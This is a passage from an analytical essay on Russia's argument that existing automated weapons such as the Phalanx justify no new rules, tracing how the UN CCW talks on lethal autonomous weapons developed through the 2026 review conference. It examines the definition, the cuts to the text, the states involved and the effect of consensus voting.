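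But a government can drop limits that it adopted at its own discretion. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's captain had watched the jet and held fire. The United States then gave its captains in the Gulf much more latitude to shoot, and the following year the Vincennes destroyed the Iranian airliner. The change was understandable, and nobody can show that stricter rules would have saved the airliner, but the United States loosened its limits in the conditions in which civilians most needed them.

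*Losing control* (Acheson, 2017) reports that Russia's delegates told the GGE that the problem with IHL was poor compliance, not missing rules. They also warned that a special approach to reviewing one type of weapon could "shatter" the universality of Article 36 reviews. France also called existing law sufficient. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC accepted that existing law was sufficient as a starting point, but said that national reviews alone could produce inconsistent results, with one state approving a weapon almost without restrictions and another imposing many. Her point weakens Russia's argument about compliance, because it is hard to comply with a standard, or to catch violations, when each government sets its own. The case for new rules has a weakness too, because a new rule can be just as vague as an old one, as with the undefined "affirmative human decision" in American law.

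### Weapons that move, attack people or learn

In March 2019 the ICRC distinguished between weapons whose target a person chooses and weapons that determine the exact time and place of an attack based on their surroundings. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) records the ICRC's view that air defence systems did the latter only "to a limited extent". How far the good record of these systems applies to a new weapon depends on how many of their limits the new weapon would keep.

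**Mobile weapons** don't operate in a fixed setting. Most air-defence systems use autonomy for targeting but not for movement, so their users know roughly where any attack will happen. A weapon that searches a wide area for hours may meet civilians or friendly troops its users didn't expect when they launched it. Autonomous movement can also do harm even if targeting works perfectly. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting imagined a ground robot with strict limits on what it could attack but none on its route, driving through a village. Russia could correctly say that commanders can confine a mobile weapon to an area and a period, as they already do with some missiles, but the ICRC is asking for a rule that requires them to do so.

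Lawful targets are harder to identify when a weapon attacks people. Few harmless objects fly at a warship at missile speed, but civilians and fighters may look alike, and a fighter who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target. Sentry guns offer little evidence of how such a weapon behaves without an operator, since buyers have reportedly kept one in charge of firing.

Russia's strongest argument here is that a machine has no life to protect. The ICRC summary records a discussion of the 2004 battle of Fallujah, where US Marines had to tell civilians from combatants in a split second. The speaker said a machine might wait longer than a soldier for signs of hostility. Christopher Korpela of the US Military Academy similarly told the GGE in 2017 that autonomous weapons could respond more discriminately in cities by engaging a single combatant. Brown had told the same session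 that a robot in a city would struggle to open a door, let alone tell a child from a combatant. That objection is weaker now because robots have improved a great deal. But someone would have to collect new evidence that new weapons are better at recognition, because the interception of nine Iraqi missiles doesn't show that.

Weapons that learn from data don't follow written rules that people can inspect. After the Tornado's destruction, investigators could examine Patriot's programmed criteria, see that they were too broad and say how to tighten them. The ICRC warned that with many machine-learning systems, users cannot tell how the software reached its output. Such software may also pick up biases from its data, and an enemy may be able to trick it. Its errors may not resemble human ones, which makes them harder to foresee.

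Russia could fairly reply that a weapon's legality depends on what it does, that enough testing can measure this without anyone reading the software, and that even people cannot fully explain their split-second decisions. Testing does help, especially if the software stops learning before the weapon enters service. But a test measures performance only under the conditions tested, and even good testing protects people only when somebody is obliged to act on the results. Patriot's identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises before 2003, according to the Defense Science Board, and the Army had still not fixed it.

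Russia has also resisted examining the new weapons directly. At the GGE's August 2019 session, it called discussion of their potential dangers "premature" until somebody produced them, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Russia, United States attempt to legitimize killer robots*. The campaign's response mostly listed the moral, legal and technical concerns and the growing support for a ban, and did not address the argument from existing weapons. A stronger reply would have been that if states may not discuss future weapons until they exist, and must leave existing weapons alone because they work well, regulation is never appropriate. Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland had already objected in 2017 to confining the talks to future technology. Switzerland argued that weapons with some autonomy today help to show how later ones could comply with the law.

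### The ban on blinding lasers

The CCW's history includes a counterexample to the idea that new law is unnecessary where existing law applies. In October 1995 its parties adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army had put these weapons into wide use. IHL, including its rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, already applied to them, but governments disagreed about whether that rule made deliberate blinding unlawful. The protocol settled the question for its parties, and Russia later joined it.

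The drafters also accounted for lasers already in service, which armies relied on to measure distances and guide bombs but which could damage eyes by accident. The protocol bans weapons designed to blind but permits legitimate military lasers that may blind incidentally, provided users take feasible precautions against it. States could therefore change the law without giving up their rangefinders.

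Since 2017, Russia has answered that LAWS are a far broader and more complex class than blinding weapons. This argument has some merit, because blinding is a single, easily described injury that few armed forces depended on inflicting, whereas autonomy is a way of operating that many kinds of weapon share. Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, a professor at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, told the GGE that the CCW's protocols deal with specific weapons and that states were not ready for a binding instrument without a definition. He suggested that they consider non-binding guidelines or guiding principles instead.

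The difference in breadth is a good reason not to copy the laser ban wholesale. It is a weaker reason to have no rules, because states could write rules for a narrower group within the class, such as weapons designed to attack people without an operator's approval. Such rules would still allow ships to carry the Phalanx.

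## How much has the argument shaped the negotiations?

Russia wanted the talks to exclude existing weapons from the definition of LAWS and to produce no new law. Since 2019, other states have moved somewhat closer to Russia's position on the definition, but most have moved further from its position on new law. Russia has relied on its power to block agreement there.

### The guiding principles of 2019

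In November 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles for the talks. The first affirms that international humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including lethal autonomous ones. This principle resembles Russia's March 2019 paper but cannot have come from it, because the Group of Governmental Experts had finalised ten of the eleven principles, including this one, by the end of 2018.

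In *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Article 36, a British group that presses for public scrutiny of weapons, wrote of the line, "In itself it adds nothing." No state had argued the opposite, and the group suspected that delegations liked repeating the point because nobody could contest it.

The criticism is fair, and it also limits how far Russia can rely on the principle, which does not say that the law is sufficient. In the introduction to the principles, states noted "potential challenges" that the new technologies pose to IHL, and they left the results of future discussions open. Russia could find more support in the principle that human-machine interaction "may take various forms", which fits its wish to let each state choose its own methods of control. Another principle is that states should consider how the technology could help uphold IHL. Article 36 attributed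 that one mainly to the United States.

By 2023 the group had concluded that states should limit the types of targets autonomous weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

### A definition close to the one Russia opposed

From 2024 the GGE worked on a rolling text, a set of draft elements that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks.

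This working characterisation is close to the critical-functions definition that Russia had rejected in 2018. Unlike Russia's own definition, it does not exempt munitions. It also does not exempt a weapon because an operator has set its target parameters, as a Phalanx crew does when it adjusts the gun's limits on target speed.

The drafters left room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", without naming any. The chair, In den Bosch, had explained part of the difficulty in a 2025 briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, where he said the "in- or exclusion of existing (defensive) systems" was among the controversial points. He did not identify the states that wanted these systems excluded.

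### Weapons whose targets a person has chosen

By June 2026 the chair had added an exclusion under which a weapon would not count as a LAWS if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determined "the specific target or group of targets". When the GGE opened its last session on 31 August, Norway called the new version "a marked step back". Norway said it understood that some delegations wanted to exclude uncontroversial existing systems, such as close-in weapons and some fire-and-forget munitions. It would have left them in because, in its view, they raise no particular concern about human control. Norway's remarks are in the machine-made transcript of the morning meeting, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

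Most of the dispute was about the word "group". The ICRC feared that a "group of targets" could mean a whole class, such as tanks in general. A weapon could then select which tank to attack and still fall outside the definition, as long as a person had named the class. Pakistan saw the same danger in a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area for a long time. The ICRC, Norway, Switzerland and others therefore preferred "group of specific targets", so that a person would have chosen each one. The chair proposed "specific group of targets".

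Russia accepted the chair's wording and rejected the alternative. It called the exclusion a "very elegant balance" and warned against disturbing it. It also wanted the definition to require "causing death to a person", saying that weapons that damage only infrastructure were outside the group's mandate. But it insisted on broadening the definition to include systems whose sensors, command and weapons are in separate units.

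Russia did not mention weapons already in service in any of this. China did, saying that emerging technologies should not include those that "have existed for long" or conventional weapons that the law already regulates. According to the United Nations transcript, Czechia, a NATO member, asked the group that afternoon not to include air and missile defences or active protection systems for vehicles, which have to respond under strict time constraints. Russia's papers had not used air defences as an example.

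Brazil raised a further problem. A loitering munition might search for its assigned target for hours or days while the situation around the target changed. To meet this concern, the chair proposed that people must also determine "the moment of engagement" before a weapon could fall outside the definition. Several owners of ordinary munitions objected:

- Britain pointed out that nobody fixes the precise moment at which a mine or a precision-guided munition will strike. It preferred "circumstances of engagement".
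- Singapore made the same point about missiles and torpedoes, and India about cruise missiles.
- Turkey, which called the exclusion "dear to our heart", said that fire-and-forget weapons would now count as LAWS.

Russia said it could agree to the chair's addition if everyone else did. This was surprisingly flexible, since in 2018 it had told the group to leave existing weapons alone. Perhaps it expected others to object. It may also have cared less about the scope of a non-binding text.

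On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, the chair said for the record that a "specific group of targets" means one that personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified, and not a category within which the weapon picks its own targets, according to the United Nations transcript. He added that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. China had wanted it to cover only systems designed primarily to kill people. In response, the chair had given the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved to be an excellent anti-tank weapon.

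### The Phalanx under this wording

Suppose a ship's crew puts its Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun can then identify, select and engage a missile without an operator's help, so it meets the basic description of a LAWS. The crew has set limits on target speed but doesn't know which missile will come. It has specified only a category, "fast objects heading for the ship", so the gun is a LAWS on the chair's interpretation. The gun normally shoots at missiles, but it still qualifies because its shells are capable of killing an aircraft's crew.

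If an operator picks out one missile on the screen and orders the gun to engage it, a person carrying out the attack has determined the specific target. The exclusion therefore seems to apply, even though the gun can still fire by itself. It is debatable whether the computer or the operator determined the target when the computer proposes it and the operator merely consents. If a captain sees four missiles on radar and releases the gun against those four, they might count as a formation that the captain has identified. Norway thought the relation between the exclusion and the rule on target parameters was "not entirely clear" and was content to settle it later.

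Russia failed to get an exemption for existing weapons as a class. The drafters instead offered an exemption that depends on who chose the target and would treat new and old weapons the same way.

Being covered by the characterisation might also restrict a navy very little. Pakistan told the group that the characterisation does not by itself prohibit anything. The measures in the December draft include limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. A Phalanx defending its own ship, with a crew that can switch it off, already meets most of them. A navy would have difficulty using it under a rule that people must review each target before an attack, but the GGE dropped a rule of that kind in September.

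### What the September report left out

Cuts to the text began before the final day. The December draft had a paragraph under which states "shall refrain from manufacturing" or acquiring lethal autonomous weapons systems that nobody could use lawfully. On 3 September the chair removed the paragraph on manufacture. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal.

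The next day Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that the two countries' opposition had put agreement in doubt. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) says their diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors. They removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, along with provisions on ethical considerations and on human review of targets identified by AI. The IANS report relays a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Dropping human review suits any owner of automatic air defences, but the United States owns them as well as Russia, and the change suits users of newer weapons at least as much.

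The group adopted the remaining text by consensus. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In den Bosch called the text "a monumental result" when he presented it the following week to a preparatory meeting for the review conference. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

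Even before the cuts, much of the text restated existing law. The December draft prohibited lethal autonomous weapons systems that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and international humanitarian law already forbids all such weapons. Most of the new content was in the practical measures, which the drafters worded with "should". Turkey joined the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. A state could accept the text and still believe existing law is sufficient.

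Russia welcomed the report at the preparatory meeting, then said its position "remains unchanged", according to the UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions, wanted states to decide on the forms of human control, and hoped the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) would remain a forum for discussions. It mentioned the advantages of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but not the record of weapons in service.

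### The review conference of November 2026

Before the GGE's last session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. At that session, Brazil spoke for 39 parties that held this view, including France, which had called existing law sufficient in 2017.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on the 21st. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, reports Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Others wanted to finish within a year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led that push, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. Løvold, who plainly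 favours a treaty, describes how the wording shrank:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
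| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"; no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Even the 2:00 version left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly explained that Moscow had not instructed the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind. The conference agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal force remains undecided.

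This is arguably progress. The mandate has changed from formulating elements of an instrument to producing the instrument itself, which could still become a binding protocol. States also have an agreed text to start from, which they lacked in 2023.

Campaigners saw the result as a failure, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Løvold, called it "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Foulkes (2026), in *Killer robots*, also reported that the talks had failed to produce binding rules. The pessimists have the stronger case for now, because any state that refused to negotiate in November can later refuse to adopt a binding instrument. The new mandate will not be worth much more than the old one unless Russia and the United States change their policies.

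### Argument or veto?

The CCW works by consensus, so the outcome in November is no evidence that Russia's argument about existing automated weapons persuaded anyone. A vote is a better test because no single state can block it. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. States voted 156 to 5 in favour, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Some of the 156 may want only a non-binding instrument, but few governments seem to have concluded that nothing further is needed.

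American policy also affected the negotiations. In 2024 the United States was one of more than 60 countries to sign a Blueprint for Action on military AI at a summit in Seoul. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the follow-up agreement. By September 2026, American and Russian diplomats were both cutting safeguards. The argument about existing weapons cannot explain the change in the American position, because the United States had been citing such weapons since 2019.

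Military interest explains more of the negotiations than Russia's argument does. Many states, "if not all", are deeply interested in some of the capabilities that LAWS promise, according to in den Bosch (2025). Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, judges that innovation, military advantage and great-power status appear to matter most. In July 2026 a Russian drone that used AI to decide where and when to strike hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to a New York Times report cited by Asia Times. A government with such drones has a motive to resist limits on them, whether or not existing automated weapons such as ships' guns have a good record.

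The argument most likely influenced the definition, where the wish to protect existing weapons clearly affected the drafting. But it is hard to establish how much of that effect was due to Russia. States were already arguing about deployed weapons in November 2017, before Russia made its case in full, and the states that defended those weapons in August 2026 did not cite Russia's papers. Automatic air defences are so widespread that many governments had reason to worry about the definition without Russia's prompting.

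The argument may have made Russia's veto easier to defend. It lets Russia refuse new rules while professing full support for the old ones, which sounds better in a humanitarian forum than an appeal to military advantage. But Russia has also blocked the CCW over observers and agendas, where the argument didn't help, and put up with the criticism.
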